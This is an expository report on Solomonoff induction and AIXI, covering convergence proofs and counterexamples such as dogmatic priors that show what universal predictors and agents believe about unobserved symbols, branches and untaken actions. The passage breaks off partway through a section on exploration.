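# What Solomonoff predictors come to believe about events they never observe

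## Universal prediction and three kinds of unobserved event

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes a predictor that receives symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The predictor averages over all the computer programs that could have produced the data so far, giving short programs more weight than long ones. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable random process generates the data, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

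That theorem concerns the next symbol, given the past that actually occurred. The same averaging also gives probabilities for things that never occur, such as how the data would have continued after a different past. If the predictor guides an agent, it also gives probabilities for the results of actions the agent never takes. The agent needs these because choosing between actions requires an estimate for each.

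### Strings, programs and the prior M

A string is a finite row of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The symbols 0 and 1 are enough for most purposes because, as Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a computer can turn anything it stores into bits. A binary string x can be extended by one symbol to x0 or x1.

The theory also needs a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program written for any other computer. There are infinitely many of these, and the one a theorist picks is the reference machine. It reads its program bit by bit from an input tape that only moves forward, and it writes on an output tape that only moves forward too, so it can add symbols but never take one back. Now let fair coin flips supply the input. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x:

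$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and x* stands for x followed by anything. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which its output first begins with x. Coin flips produce a particular ten-bit program with probability 1/1024 and a particular twenty-bit program with probability about one in a million, so short programs contribute most of the sum. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

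The description complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million ones in a row have a short description, whereas a typical record of a million coin flips has none much shorter than the record itself. M(x) is roughly 2 to the power −K(x), with an error in the exponent that grows at most logarithmically with the string's length (Hutter, 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*).

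Both quantities depend on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, and researchers often treat this as harmless. Sterkenburg, a philosopher, is more cautious in his critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). The constant depends on both machines, and for a particular string, a suitable choice of the second machine can make the gap arbitrarily large. Hutter (2009) ranks the search for a "natural" machine as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. The worry is greater for events that never occur, because it is not obvious that any amount of data would remove the machine's influence in those cases.

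### Mixtures, dominance and updating

M has a second description, which makes it easier to see how learning works. Take every process whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and treat each as a hypothesis ν about the source of the data. Give each hypothesis a prior weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The weighted average

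$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

is again the Solomonoff prior. Theorists call any such average a mixture and usually write ξ for it.

Since no term in the sum is negative, dropping all but one gives M(x) ≥ $w_\nu$ν(x) for every string x, a property called dominance. If a hypothesis takes twenty bits to specify, M gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This fraction stays the same however long the string grows, while a hypothesis that keeps predicting badly falls behind by a factor that grows exponentially. The convergence theorems, with their bounds on total error, depend on dominance. Sterkenburg concludes from this that the preference for simplicity, though it gets most of the attention, matters little to these results, since any weights will do as long as every hypothesis has a positive one.

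When hypotheses are plain programs, updating on data means eliminating the programs that contradict it. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes a reference machine on which this can be done by hand. In a three-bit version, the program 000 prints zeros forever, and six others print 1, 01, 001, and so on up to 000001. (The eighth, 111, passes control to an ordinary universal machine, and the example leaves it out.) The seven programs start with equal weight, and one of them prints a 1 first, so the probability of a 1 is 1/7. If the first symbol is a 0, that program is eliminated, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 becomes 1/6. Further zeros raise it to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and after the sixth zero only the program 000 is left. The probability of a 1 rises before it collapses because this machine has such a lopsided set of programs,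 but programs are eliminated the same way on any machine.

Hypotheses that involve chance do not drop out in this way. They gain or lose weight according to the rule

$$w_\nu(x) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)}$$

If a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten takes eight more bits to describe than a fair coin, it starts with 1/256 of the fair coin's weight. Each 1 observed multiplies its relative weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so in an unbroken run of 1s the biased coin overtakes the fair coin on the tenth.

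This rule updates a hypothesis's weight using only the probability the hypothesis gave to the observed string. If two hypotheses gave that string the same probability, their weights keep their initial ratio, whatever they imply about other strings. Most of the difficulty about unobserved events comes from this.

### Lost probability and M_norm

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. A program that prints 00 and then nothing more adds to M(00) but not to M(000) or M(001). As a result, M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than the probability of x. In a measure, they always sum to exactly the probability of x.

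No procedure can identify and remove all the silent programs, because that would mean solving the halting problem. Sterkenburg traces this difficulty to an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A universal predictor must converge on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, though, one can build a sequence by computing its two probabilities at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives at most one half. That sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it, so no computable predictor is universal. The class of all semimeasures that programs can approximate from below contains a universal member, M, but M is incomputable. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never compute how far its approximation falls short.

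Researchers disagree about what the leak means. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret it as an agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no further input. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, and asks why anyone who takes seriously the possibility that the data will end would not encode it as a symbol in the sequence.

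Solomonoff's own remedy was to rescale. The normalised prior, M_norm, starts at 1 for the empty string and then follows the rule

$$M_{norm}(xa) = M_{norm}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

for each symbol a. If M gives 0.6 to a 0 and 0.2 to a 1, M_norm gives them 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the ratio of three to one and closes the gap. The denominator is never larger than M(x), so at every step M_norm multiplies by at least as much as M does, and M_norm(x) ≥ M(x) for every string. For that reason, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes, M_norm inherits dominance and predicts just as well as M.

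The choice between M and M_norm can still affect beliefs about observations that did not happen. Leike reports an example about the hypothesis that all ravens are black. When the data form a deterministic computable sequence, seeing a black raven would have lowered the probability of this hypothesis at infinitely many moments under M, but at only finitely many under M_norm.

### Agents and AIXI

A predictor of this kind only observes, while an agent also acts. In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each step, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, in order. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and messages over a network, whose observations come from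 cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

The mixture carries over with one change. Each hypothesis is now an environment, and it gives the probability of the next percept $e_t$ given the history h and the action $a_t$:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

The weights $w_\nu(h)$ change by the same rule as before, according to how much probability each environment gave to the observed percepts, given the agent's actions. The mixture takes the actions as inputs and does not assign probabilities to them, which makes it an action-conditional predictor.

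AIXI is the agent that keeps such a mixture over all computable environments, with more prior weight on simpler ones. At every step it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, assuming it will keep choosing this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward across all these environments, weighted by their priors, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

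### Three questions under one name

Researchers use "off-sequence" in three senses, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another. Hutter's 2005 paper applies the phrase to a symbol, while Martin and colleagues apply it to what an agent expects from an action it never takes. The third sense lies between these two and concerns whole continuations of the data.

Suppose a predictor has seen 010101 and the next symbol is a 0. Hutter calls the symbol that arrives at a given position on-sequence and any other symbol at that position, here the 1, off-sequence. This report calls the off-sequence symbol the missed symbol. The probability the predictor gave it can always be compared with a true value, which is zero if the source alternates strictly and one half if the source is a fair coin that happened to look regular for a while. Hutter needed the distinction because he was studying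 a simpler rule than M, one that uses only the single shortest program for each string. The numbers this rule assigns to the possible next symbols can add up to more than one. On the three-bit machine above, after a few zeros, it assigns probability 1 to both possible next symbols, so it predicts the symbol that arrives perfectly but is as wrong as possible about the missed symbol.

The question about the branch is what would have followed if the seventh symbol had been a 1, making the string 0101011. M always assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, because some program prints any given finite string and M(0101011) is therefore above zero. The true source may leave them undefined. If it alternates strictly, 0101011 has probability zero, and conditioning on it would require division by zero. In other cases the true continuation is definite but unobserved. For example, if a coin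 flip settles the first symbol and the rest strictly alternate, the branch that begins with 1 continues 01010, but an observer who saw a 0 first will never see this. The observed string 0101010 also fits rival hypotheses perfectly, such as that the source alternates forever, or that it alternates until the same symbol comes twice in a row and then prints only 1s.

A machine with two buttons illustrates the untaken action. The agent's policy is to press the left button every time, and after a hundred steps it has received a hundred coins. The right button might also pay out coins, or it might jam the machine for good, leaving the agent in what the literature calls a trap, a state of low reward with no way out. An environment in which both buttons pay and one in which the right button jams the machine both give probability 1 to the hundred coins, given the left presses.

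The other two questions also apply to this machine. The missed symbol is the empty tray that did not follow the last press of the left button, and the branch is whatever would have come after if the tray had been empty. Neither involves the right button. The agent's policy keeps the untaken action from happening, whereas the source determines which symbol comes next. The environment specifies a percept for every action, pressed or not, so there is a fact about what the right button would do even if the policy gives it a probability of zero. Predictions about the actions a policy takes are on-policy, and predictions about other actions are off-policy. A joint predictor assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its percepts. For such a predictor, pressing right is another symbol that did not come, so the distinction between the untaken action and the branch is less clear.

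The three questions have different answers, supported by several kinds of evidence. Proofs apply directly to M or ξ and are exact, but they hold only under their assumptions, usually that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Some proofs cover sequences in which only certain bits follow a rule and the rest are arbitrary. A counterexample is a particular reference machine, set of weights or environment for which a belief stays wrong. One counterexample refutes a general claim, but it does not show how common such cases are, because the person who constructed it could choose the machine.

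Thought experiments mostly deal with what the formal model leaves out. In that model, the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and observes that it suits a program playing chess or Go but often fails for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment and computed by it.

Nobody can run M, so experiments can only study it indirectly. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, implements agents that keep a Bayesian mixture over a chosen class of models, which is about as close to the theory as running code gets. Most experimental evidence comes from systems further from the theory, neural networks that learn to act from a fixed record of past behaviour or to simulate an environment. Calling these networks rough approximations of M is not very informative because, as Sterkenburg argues,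 any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine and finite limits on computation. A trained network that guesses wrongly about unfamiliar actions is therefore only weak evidence about M's beliefs, though it is good evidence about a problem the network shares with M, that of learning from data in which some actions never appear.

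## Convergence proofs: what observation guarantees

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits how wrong M can be in total. Suppose a computable source μ generates the sequence, and write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step t. At each step, take the difference between M's probability and the true probability for every symbol that could come next, square the differences and add them up. Then add the results over all steps, and average over the sequences that μ might generate. Hutter states the theorem in his 2005 paper as

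$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; K(\mu)\,\ln 2$$

up to an additive constant. The description complexity K(μ) is in bits, which the factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts into natural units, or nats. For a source that takes 20 bits to specify, the total is at most about 13.9, even over an infinite sequence. Since an infinite sum of squares can only stay finite if its terms shrink to zero, M's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability one.

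The proof first replaces the squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The KL divergence is never smaller than the sum of squared differences, so a limit on it also limits them. Next, because logarithms turn products into sums, the expected divergences of the first n steps add up to the expected value of $\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}$, where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole string so far. Finally, by dominance, this ratio is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$ for every string, so its logarithm never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) explains that the same argument works for any mixture that gives the truth a positive prior weight w, with ln(1/w) as the limit.

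### The missed symbol

The theorem also covers the symbols that did not come next, because its inner sum runs over every possible next symbol. This is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. The probabilities M gives to the possible next symbols sum to at most one, so if M gives 0.97 to the symbol that arrives, it gives at most 0.03 to all the others combined.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that in this case the shortfalls 1 − M(x_t | x_{<t}), summed over all steps, come to at most ln 2 times the complexity of the sequence. For the three-bit machine, with its seven equally weighted programs, the limit is ln 7, or about 1.95. The machine's six probabilities for a 1, from 1/7 up to 1/2, add up to about 1.59.

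Leike points out that dominance also limits how many times M can guess wrong. Whenever the symbol to which M gave the highest probability fails to appear, the one that appears instead had a probability of at most one half, so M's probability for the string so far drops by at least half. On a deterministic sequence with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, M can guess wrong at most twenty times.

The rule that uses only the shortest program lacks this protection. Hutter's 2005 paper shows how large the rule's total error can be by extending the three-bit machine to s bits. When s is 64 and the sequence is all zeros, the rule gives probability 1 to a 1 at each of about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ steps, while M's probabilities for a 1 add up to only about 44 over the same steps.

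The theorem does not specify when the errors happen. It limits the number of steps with an error above a given size, but those steps may come late, and some of them must. Consider a computable sequence and a step t. A program can print the sequence correctly up to step t − 1 and then print a wrong symbol. Apart from a fixed part that computes the sequence, it only needs to specify t, which takes K(t) bits. M includes this program, so on a binary alphabet

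$$M(\bar{x}_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\ge\; c\,2^{-K(t)}$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ is the missed symbol and the constant c depends on the sequence but not on t. Take the sequence of zeros. "Print zeros until step one billion, then a 1" is a short program because one billion has a short description, while an arbitrary nine-digit number takes about thirty bits to specify. M is therefore more prepared for a break in the pattern at one billion than at a typical step nearby.

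Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, concludes that M's probability for the wrong symbol converges to zero more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum, such as 1/t². The upper bound in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) has the same form, $2^{-K(t)}$ times a factor that depends on the complexity of the sequence. These results are consistent with Solomonoff's finite total because the numbers $2^{-K(t)}$ add up to at most one.

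Hutter asks whether the slow convergence comes from M's lost probability, and conjectures that M_norm has a similar lower bound. For computable sequences, the conjecture follows from the argument above, because rescaling never lowers the probability of a symbol, so M_norm gives the wrong symbol at least as much probability as M does.

### The rest of the future, and the branch

Leike's thesis uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 to show that M's probabilities become accurate for the whole future as well as for the next symbol. At each step t, let $d_t$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to any event, given what has already happened. The event may concern the next symbol or the entire infinite continuation. If μ is computable, $d_t$ goes to zero with probability one, which Leike calls strong merging. For example, if the source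 never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that all ravens are black approaches one, although only finitely many have been observed at any time.

Strong merging has no comparable limit on total error, and Hutter warns that convergence over an unlimited horizon can be slow. Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions. M fails to converge on some sequences that pass every computable test of having come from μ, though together these sequences have probability zero.

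The branch is harder because it requires dividing by the probability of something that did not happen. Let P and Q be two predictors whose probabilities differ by at most d on every event, and let B be a branch to which P gives probability p. For any event A,

$$P(A \mid B) - Q(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B) - Q(A \cap B)}{p} + Q(A \mid B)\,\frac{Q(B) - P(B)}{p}$$

Both fractions lie between −d/p and d/p, and Q(A | B) is at most one, so the two predictions after the branch differ by at most 2d/p. If d is 0.001, a branch of probability one half allows a disagreement of at most 0.004. A branch of probability 0.01 allows 0.2, and one of probability 0.002 allows 1, the largest disagreement possible. A different proof could not make this limit much tighter. Suppose two predictors both give a branch probability 0.01 and agree about everything outside it, but after the branch one predicts a 0 with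 probability 1 and the other predicts a 1 with probability 1. They differ by at most 0.01 on any event, but their predictions after the branch differ by 1.

For a noisy source, the inequality gives a useful guarantee. If each symbol depends on a fair coin flip, the alternative at the current step always has probability one half, so M's beliefs about what would follow it become accurate as $d_t$ shrinks. For a branch that left the observed sequence long ago, the relevant difference is the one at the step where it left. Later data cannot reduce this difference, because M's prediction after the alternative string depends only on that string. In the earlier example of a coin flip followed by strict alternation, the branch that begins with 1 left at the first step, before any data arrived. M's prediction of what follows a 1 therefore stays the same however many symbols arrive on the branch that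 begins with 0.

That answer can still improve as the question includes more of the branch's symbols. Solomonoff's total is an average over everything the source might produce, and the branch that begins with 1 has half the weight in that average. If the source takes 20 bits to specify, the total is at most 13.9, so when M predicts each symbol of that branch from the earlier ones, its expected squared errors add up to at most twice that, or about 28. For a branch of probability p, the limit is 13.9/p.

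If the source is deterministic, p is zero and the limit disappears. Using M's probability for the missed symbol as p does not help, because the symbol's true probability is zero. That makes d at least as large as M's probability, so 2d/p is at least 2.

### Actions

Solomonoff's theorem carries over to an agent almost unchanged. With a policy π, the true environment μ generates a history h with probability

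$$\mu^{\pi}(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step k. For the mixture, replace μ with ξ. Dividing one product by the other cancels every factor of π, because the same policy chooses the actions in both. Only the percept probabilities remain, and *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* accordingly describes the actions as "pure spectators" in the generalisation. Dominance then limits the logarithm of the ratio to ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) states the result for squared errors, given the actions, with K(μ) ln 2 as the limit.

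The policy reappears when one takes the average over histories. At each step, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | h), and only then does the error for a count. Separating the actions gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h_{<t})\; \mathrm{KL}_t(a)\Big] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t(a)$ is the divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next percept if the agent takes action a at step t. The limit applies to the total over all actions, and so to each action separately.

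If an environment needs 20 bits to specify, the total is 13.9 nats. The error for an action is the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event concerning the next percept. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least twice the square of this error. Each step on which the error for the action taken exceeds 0.1 therefore contributes at least 0.02 nats, so there are at most about 693 such steps on average. A single run may have more, but the chance that it has more than 6,930 is at most one in ten.

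Suppose the policy takes some action 1% of the time. An error above 0.1 about this action adds only 0.0002 nats per step to the total that the theorem bounds, because the agent rarely tests it. The limit rises to about 69,300 steps, a hundred times as many, but the expected number of trials is still 1% of that, or 693. The theorem therefore limits the expected number of times that the agent tries an action while it is badly wrong about it.

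If the probability of the action falls over time, whether there is any guarantee depends on the expected total number of trials. With probability 1/t at step t, that total grows without limit, so the error cannot stay above 0.1 forever, although the theorem allows it to stay there for roughly $10^{300}$ steps. With probability 1/t², the total never reaches two, and the theorem allows an error above 0.1 at every step.

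The bound does not limit errors about actions the policy never takes. Consider again the machine with two buttons and the agent that always presses the left one. Suppose the right button in fact pays, but the mixture divides its weight equally between the button paying and the button jamming the machine. It then gives probability one half to a coin after a right press. The divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so twenty right presses with an error of that size would use up the whole 13.9-nat bound. Because the agent presses right with probability zero, the error uses none of the bound and can last forever.

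The problem is worse for AIXI because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Unless two actions tie, it gives every other action probability zero, so the theorem covers only one action per step. If AIXI presses the right button at step 5, that press counts only towards its error about the right button at step 5.

Beliefs about untaken actions can still be right without a guarantee. Left presses can provide evidence about the right button if the hypotheses connect the two. If both buttons draw on the same supply of coins, an empty tray after a left press lowers the weight of every hypothesis with a full supply, which changes the prediction for a right press. Whether such connections exist depends on the hypotheses and their prior weights, and the counterexamples in the next section exploit this dependence.

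*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* also bounds the total error when the true environment is not in the mixture. For any hypothesis ρ in the mixture, the total error over n steps is at most the divergence of ρ from the truth over those steps, plus the logarithm of one over ρ's prior weight. If this divergence stays bounded as n grows, the mixture still converges to the truth. If it grows more slowly than n, the average error per step goes to zero.

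This limit can also guarantee that the agent learns to predict its own percepts sooner in cases where the true environment is in the mixture, because the divergence of ρ counts only the actions that the agent takes. A hypothesis that is right about those actions and wrong about all others has a divergence of zero. Suppose the simplest such hypothesis takes 12 bits and the true environment takes 20. The limit on total error then falls from 13.9 nats to 8.3. But the agent's observations never distinguish the two hypotheses, so the false one keeps 256 times the weight of the true one.

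### The value of the agent's own policy

An agent chooses actions by their long-run reward, so it needs more than the probability of the next percept. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike's thesis proves that a learner's estimate of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value, under conditions that depend on how well the learner's beliefs merge with the truth.

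With strong merging, the estimate converges with probability one for any discounting. This is because the scaled sum of rewards lies between 0 and 1, so its expected values under two sets of beliefs differ by at most the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Under strong merging, that gap goes to zero.

Weak merging requires accurate beliefs only about the next few steps, so the theorem also needs a bounded effective horizon. This means that the number of steps containing nearly all of the remaining discount weight does not grow over time. If each reward counts 99% as much as the one before it, the next 459 steps always contain at least 99% of that weight, and later rewards can change the value by at most 0.01. If the discount instead falls as a power of time, such as 1/t², the horizon grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, and accuracy over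 a fixed number of steps is no longer enough.

In Leike's third case, almost weak merging, the beliefs may deviate from the truth on an ever smaller fraction of steps. With a bounded horizon, the error in the estimated value goes to zero on average over time, though it may occasionally be large. This case covers the speed prior, a variant of M that penalises slow programs, in environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

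A Bayesian mixture satisfies the strongest of these conditions whenever it contains the true environment. The mixture dominates that environment, so it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability there, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies strong merging. Strong merging therefore holds for AIXI in any computable environment, and for any other policy a Bayesian learner might follow.

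Together with the branch inequality, strong merging also implies that the estimated values of some alternative actions become accurate. Given the history, the true environment and the mixture assign the same probability p to the agent's next action, because both take it from the policy. The second fraction in the inequality is therefore zero, and the bound falls from 2d/p to d/p. If the policy always gives an action at least a 1% chance, the estimated value of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards is off by at most 100d, which still goes to zero. For an action with probability zero, the inequality again gives no bound.

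Leike draws the same boundary between the actions an agent takes, whose value it comes to know, and untaken actions, whose value it may never find out. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) treats on-policy value convergence as a requirement that any learning algorithm might meet, and notes that an algorithm can meet it without its model of the environment converging to the truth. In particular, the algorithm may never learn the value of the best policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes how this can happen. An agent that underestimates a better policy may not follow it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct the estimate. If the policy keeps trying every action, on-policy learning covers them all, which is why later theorems require exploration.

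The two buttons show that an agent can stay in this position without reasoning incorrectly. Suppose the left button pays 0.5 per step, and the agent considers it equally likely that the right button pays 0.9 per step or permanently jams the machine. Pressing right has an expected value of 0.45 per step, the average of 0.9 and 0, so the agent presses left. Its estimate of its own policy's value is exactly right, and both hypotheses predict every coin it receives. If the right button actually pays 0.9, the agent earns 0.4 less per step than it could for as long as it runs.

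*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents the convergence of the mixture to the true environment as a reason to hope that AIXI's actions will approach the best ones, but does not claim to prove that they will.

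## Counterexamples: wrong beliefs that no observation corrects

An agent that only ever presses the left button can stay wrong about the right one however long it runs, and the update rule shows why. Take two hypotheses ν₁ and ν₂ with prior weights w₁ and w₂. After a history h, their odds are

$$\frac{w_1(h)}{w_2(h)}=\frac{w_1\,\nu_1(h)/\xi(h)}{w_2\,\nu_2(h)/\xi(h)}=\frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{\nu_1(h)}{\nu_2(h)}$$

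where ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h, given the actions. The mixture's own probability ξ(h) cancels. If the two hypotheses gave the percepts the same probability, the last fraction is 1, and the odds are what they were before the agent had seen anything. The argument uses nothing about the length of the history, the policy or the source of the prior weights.

The weights do change. Suppose "the right button pays" and "the right button jams the machine" start with 1% each, and a hundred left presses eliminate every other hypothesis. Both then rise to 50%. The agent is now certain that one of the two is true, but it knows no more than before about which.

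### Exceptions for untried actions

A false hypothesis of this kind exists for every environment. For any action that the policy never takes, there is a program that behaves like the true environment μ until the agent takes that action and differently afterwards. It consists of the program for μ plus a clause that specifies the action and what follows it. If the clause adds 15 bits, the odds are 32,768 to 1 in favour of the true program, and they stay the same however long the agent runs.

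One exception with odds like these does little harm. The value of a policy lies between 0 and 1, so the exception can lower the estimated value of the untried action by at most about 0.00003. But a thousand different exceptions of 15 bits each would together have about 3% of the weight of μ. The number of exceptions this short depends on the reference machine.

The choice of universal computer can also reverse the odds. Some universal computers run the false environment whenever the program begins with a particular five-bit code, but need 25 bits for the true one. The odds are then 2²⁰ to one, about a million to one, against the true environment. The convergence theorems still hold, and because the false environment makes correct predictions for every action the agent takes, they limit the total error to 5 ln 2, or about 3.5 nats. The agent predicts its own percepts very well but is badly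 wrong about one consequence of an action it never takes.

Nor does a passive predictor escape this. M's prediction after a string that did not occur depends only on that string, so two reference machines that disagree about it will go on disagreeing. How far apart can they be? Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a lemma that settles the matter: a weighted average of a universal mixture and any single hypothesis is again a universal mixture, as long as the universal part has a positive share. Let ρ₀ print a 1 and then zeros forever, let ρ₁ print ones forever, and define

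$$M_0 = 0.01\,M + 0.99\,\rho_0, \qquad M_1 = 0.01\,M + 0.99\,\rho_1$$

Suppose the first symbol is a 0. Both ρ₀ and ρ₁ give this probability zero, so M₀ and M₁ both equal 0.01 M on every string that begins with a 0. This factor cancels in their conditional probabilities, so their predictions for every later symbol are the same as M's. But M₀ still gives a probability of at least 0.99 to a 0 after an initial 1, while M₁ gives it at most 0.01. Two universal predictors can therefore make identical predictions on all the data and still disagree almost as much as possible about a branch they never observe.

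Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are observed sequences on which their predictions fail to converge. Together, those sequences have probability zero under any computable source, so this is a minor worry for on-sequence predictions. Off-sequence predictions can disagree even when the observed sequence is not one of these exceptions.

### The dogmatic prior

Changing the machine changes the number of errors a predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter asked whether the choice of machine matters as little for an agent, and found that it can change everything AIXI does.

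Their construction starts from any computable policy π, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν. As long as the agent's actions match π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first action that π would not have taken, ν switches to a reward of 0 and never switches back. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. A program can compute π and can approximate ξ from below, so it can approximate ν as well, which makes ν a legitimate hypothesis. The new mixture is

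$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small positive ε.

This mixture is still universal because every environment keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight. If ε is 0.01, that fraction is 1/200, and the bound on total error rises by ln 200, about 5.3 nats. By the standards of the convergence theorems, ξ' is nearly as good a predictor as ξ.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every history the same probability, so their odds in the mixture stay at 1 to ε. The probability that a deviation leads to hell is therefore always 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε is 0.01. If the agent keeps following π, its expected value equals ξ's estimate, because ν and ξ agree about π. If it deviates, it gets 0 with probability 1/(1 + ε) and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). So whenever ξ's estimate of the value of π is above ε, the next action of π is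 the only optimal one.

An agent whose policy π earns 0.02 per step will thus pass over an alternative that earns 0.9, as long as its estimate of π's value stays above 0.01. Learning does not change this, because the estimate converges to the true value, 0.02, which is high enough to keep the agent on π. The agent will deviate only when it expects almost nothing from π, since it then has little to lose.

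Leike's thesis reaches the same conclusion without the odd hypothesis ν, which contains the whole mixture ξ. There, every environment gets a twin that behaves identically under π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. While the agent follows π, the odds between an environment and its twin never change. Leike and Hutter add that any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions can have this problem if the theorist may reweight the prior freely. They name one notable exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. These environments have a visible state and contain no hell, since the agent can recover from any mistake.

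Several corollaries concern which policies one can make look optimal by choosing the prior. Because of discounting, only the first k steps matter much, for some k, and there are finitely many histories of that length. One can therefore set ε below the smallest value that ξ gives π on any of them. With the resulting prior, AIXI copies π for k steps, and its value is within any chosen margin of π's in every environment, computable or not. If the agent has a finite lifetime, AIXI copies π exactly, and π need not be computable.

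A second group concerns the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure. If AIXI uses a dogmatic machine, its score on a measure that uses a different machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly if the measure's machine is changed instead. If the measure gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. On a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence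 only relative to the choice of machine.

In a simple example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per step, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI cares only about the next step, the prior no longer makes it follow π, because whenever π is about to be wrong, AIXI has nothing to lose by deviating.

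The indifference prior misleads an agent even about actions it does take. It applies to an agent with two actions and a finite lifetime of m steps. On the altered machine, the first m bits of every program form a mask, and each mask bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions at that step. Since the mask bits are fair coin flips, the percepts of the first m steps do not depend on the actions under this prior, and every policy is optimal. Suppose the agent presses left at step one and gets a reward. Either left presses are rewarded and the mask left the action alone, or right presses are rewarded and the mask swapped it. The next mask bit is a fresh coin flip, so the reward does not tell the agent which action to take next. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because every program on this machine is longer than m bits, so the bound allows an average error of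 more than 0.69 nats per step over the agent's lifetime. Unlike with the dogmatic prior, an agent that lived much longer than m steps would learn what its actions do.

### When trying the other option pays

It matters that hell is a trap. Suppose an agent knows that option A gives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever. It assigns probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that option B gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that B never gives any reward. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, staying with A is worth 0.6.

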